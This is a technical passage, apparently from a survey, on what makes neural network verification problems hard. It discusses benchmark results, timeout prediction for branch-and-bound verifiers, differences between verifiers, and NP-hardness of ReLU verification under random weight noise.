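Troxell and colleagues tested each measurement by itself as a predictor of timeouts, but the clearest evidence comes from problems with unusual combinations of measurements. Loose bounds are enough to make a problem hard, even when the function is simple. The input-corner networks have a local-region complexity of 0 and an effective gradient dimension of almost 0, yet verifiers slow down and time out on them as the interval gap grows.

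Two older benchmarks show a similar pattern. In a set of 90 problems with fully connected digit classifiers, the last 16 had interval gaps above 200,000, several orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In oval21, a set of convolutional photograph classifiers, seven problems were each proved by at most two of the five verifiers, and all seven had effective gradient dimensions above 1,000. In both cases, Troxell and colleagues treat the extreme value as the probable obstacle, but the networks also differ in other ways.

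The unstable fraction had little effect on how often verifiers timed out when the effective gradient dimension was small. One possible reason is that a layer's neurons create far fewer linear regions if they all depend on a single input than if they depend on ten. With a single input, a verifier can settle many neurons at once by splitting that input. Counting unstable neurons without considering which inputs they depend on can therefore greatly overestimate the difficulty.

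The most controlled test used the polynomial networks. Troxell and colleagues started with 100 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, an activation of degree 10 and a gap of 0.005 between the box and the nearest known boundary point, then changed one setting at a time. They gave α,β-CROWN five problems per setting and 5 minutes per problem.

| Setting changed | Values | Timeouts out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 0 at every value |
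| Hidden neurons | 50, 100, 200, 300, 500 | 0 at every value |
| Degree | 2 to 16 | 0 at every value |
| Degree | 18, 20, 22 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Gap to the boundary | 0.005, 0.001, 0.0001 | 0, 1, 4 |

Only the degree and the gap made a difference in this range. Going from 50 to 100 inputs raises the Euclidean distance degree of such a network from under 10^48 to over 10^95, yet the average time fell slightly, from 9 seconds to 8. The problems that α,β-CROWN solved took between 6 and 10 seconds on average at every setting, so as difficulty rose, it suddenly began to time out rather than taking gradually longer. With five problems per setting, it is uncertain exactly where the timeouts begin.

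### Predicting timeouts during the search

A verifier's progress can also help predict a timeout. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, stopped runs that were unlikely to finish within a 10-minute limit. Every 10 seconds, they used a model made up of 200 decision trees to predict from the state of the search whether the verifier would time out, and they ended the run if the model's confidence in a timeout was above 99%.

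In tests on 11 benchmarks with the verifiers α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, stopping runs that a model predicted would time out saved 64% of the running time on average and lost few problems that would otherwise have been solved. Among runs longer than 10 seconds, the model correctly predicted 84% of the timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. The largest saving, 95%, was on a benchmark where the verifiers solved most problems either within the first 10 seconds or not at all.

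The most useful information for prediction was the number of subproblems and, for α,β-CROWN, the current bound. The number of unstable neurons contributed little. Kaulen and colleagues think this is because that number limits the depth of the complete search tree, which a verifier cannot explore in 10 minutes. They trained a separate prediction model for each verifier and each network, so network size, depth and number of inputs were constant and could not help the prediction. The result therefore does not show that network size is irrelevant.

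Predicting the exact running time was much harder. After the first 10 seconds, a second model explained 88% of the variation in α,β-CROWN's times on one small network, but on some other networks its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that these predictions did not generalise well enough to be useful.

### The same problem is hard for one verifier and easy for another

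*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) compared five CPU verifiers and three GPU verifiers on 79 image classifiers. The researchers ran each verifier with its default settings, as most users would. No verifier was best on all problems.

König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, gives the number of problems that at least one verifier in each group solved, at a radius of 0.012:

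| Images and activation | Problems | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ReLU | 2,500 | 1,913 (77%) | 2,308 (92%) |
| Digits, sigmoid | 600 | 581 (97%) | 307 (51%) |
| Digits, tanh | 600 | 556 (93%) | 319 (53%) |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 2,500 | 972 (39%) | 2,364 (95%) |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid | 600 | 0 | 547 (91%) |
| CIFAR-10, tanh | 600 | 0 | 497 (83%) |

Among the digit classifiers, sigmoid networks seem easier to verify than ReLU networks for one group and much harder for the other, so the conclusion about the activation function depends on which group is used.

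The table also shows that verifiers running on graphics processors solved a higher share of problems for CIFAR-10 networks, which have 3,072 inputs, than for digit networks, which have 784. This mostly reflects how easily attacks succeed on CIFAR-10, so it is weak evidence of how hard the proofs are. Of the 2,364 solved CIFAR-10 problems with ReLU, 2,262 ended in counterexamples, compared with 128 of the 2,308 for digits.

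Only 42 of the 2,500 problems for ReLU networks that classify digits were solved by all five CPU-based verifiers. One weak verifier would be enough to keep this number low, so it doesn't by itself show that the verifiers complement one another. Better evidence comes from the 2022 competition, where the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN had competitive results on fully connected networks, but each solved many problems that the other did not. König and colleagues therefore suggest running several verifiers in parallel, or choosing one for each problem.

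### Solved rates across benchmarks

The yearly competition covers a much wider range of networks, but its results do not isolate the effect of any factor. Its rules, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), work well for comparing tools but badly for comparing benchmarks. The people who propose a benchmark choose its problems and time limits. They may divide the six hours allowed per benchmark among six problems of an hour each or 100 problems of 3.6 minutes each. Each team can tune its tool to the published benchmarks, pick one of several types of machine, and decide which benchmarks to enter. In 2025, CORA entered 9 of the 25 benchmarks and nnenum 12, while α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered all of them.

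On every benchmark, the best tool receives 100 points and the others receive a proportional share, so the scores do not measure absolute difficulty either. A tool that solves 5 of 100 problems receives all 100 points if no other tool solves more.

Solved rates are more informative, but they do not follow network size or input dimension. In the 2026 results in the previous section, α,β-CROWN solved every problem on VGG-16 but well under two thirds of those on the much smaller vision transformers. The attention layers may explain part of this gap, but so may the removal of easy problems from the transformer benchmark.

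The early stopping experiments allow a fairer comparison because α,β-CROWN ran on the same hardware with a 10-minute limit for every problem. In the table, adversarial training means training on altered images.

| Network | Images | Training | Radius | Solved | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 × 100 neurons | Digits | Ordinary | 0.026 | 868 of 960 | 31.4 h |
| Convolutional, "Conv Big" | Digits | Certified | 0.3 | 918 of 929 | 1.5 h |
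| Convolutional, "Marabou" | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.012 | 193 of 500 | 51.7 h |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 1/255 | 251 of 500 | 41.9 h |
| Residual | CIFAR-100 | Adversarial and certified | 1/255 | 361 of 500 | 24.7 h |
| Residual | TinyImageNet | Adversarial and certified | 1/255 | 421 of 500 | 14.6 h |

Conv Big has about 48,000 neurons, almost 100 times as many as the fully connected network above it, and its perturbation radius is more than 11 times as large. α,β-CROWN still took a twentieth of the time. The most likely reason is Conv Big's certified training, which can outweigh both size and radius.

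The last two rows have the same radius, network type and training method, and both benchmarks exclude problems that a simple bound or an attack can settle. TinyImageNet has larger images, yet α,β-CROWN solved more of its problems. A larger input therefore does not always make verification harder, although the two networks were also trained on different tasks.

### Factors that these benchmarks hardly vary

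Nearly all this evidence concerns local robustness of image classifiers. GDVB, VeriStress-GT, the early-stopping study and the comparison by König and colleagues all use properties with arity 1, linear predicates and a small region around a fixed input. They provide little evidence about how difficulty changes when only the arity or the predicate degree rises.

The two-run benchmarks in the 2026 competition have no matching one-run problems. The main evidence on quadratic properties comes from a few controllers, such as those Teuber and colleagues used to test Mosaic. The polynomial networks of VeriStress-GT vary the degree of the activation function, not of the property. A verifier can attach a polynomial property to the network as a final operation, so the sudden timeouts above degree 16 may also be relevant to properties, but nobody has tested this directly.

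König and colleagues expect their findings to apply broadly because most verification tasks can be rewritten as local robustness problems. However, the rewriting can add copies of the network and extra neurons that link them, so a verifier that performs well on an ordinary image classifier may not perform well on the resulting composite network.

### What worst-case hardness implies for trained networks

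The NP-hardness proofs use networks whose weights encode a logical formula. Training is not designed to produce such networks, and they may be hard to verify only because their weights are set so precisely. If so, small random changes to the weights would make them easy to verify. A similar effect occurs in linear programming, where the simplex method can take exponential time on specially constructed problems but takes polynomial time on average after small random changes to them.

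Soltanalian's theorem rules out such a guarantee for ReLU verification. The proof uses formulas with m clauses in which either all clauses can be true together or every assignment makes at least m/10 of them false. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard. Soltanalian turns the formula into a network with four neurons per clause, whose maximum output is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. The maximum is therefore m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 19m/60, which is halfway between these two values and m/60 from each.

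Noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 affects up to 14m + 4 weights and biases. Adding up their largest possible effects shows that the expected change in the output is at most about 0.009m, which is less than m/60 (about 0.017m). The probability that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), or 0.03% for m = 64 clauses. A fast verifier for the noisy networks would therefore solve the original formulas.

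The argument works because the margin grows with the network. Soltanalian illustrates this with networks of identical blocks. If every block contributes to the margin, the noise level at which a simple bound guarantees the answer in half of the trials stays near 0.0011 as the network grows from 1 block to 128. If only one block contributes, that level falls from 0.0012 to 0.0000085. In practice, the hardest queries tend to lie very close to the robustness radius, but these networks are hard in the worst case even though their maximum output differs from the threshold by at least 5%.

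The noise in this theorem is fixed before verification begins, so the verifier works with constant weights. Wurm contrasts this with the case in which the weights remain unknown during verification and the problem becomes ∃R-complete.

In Soltanalian's theorem, an adversary chooses the network before the noise is added, so the theorem does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms for networks that training has given wide margins.
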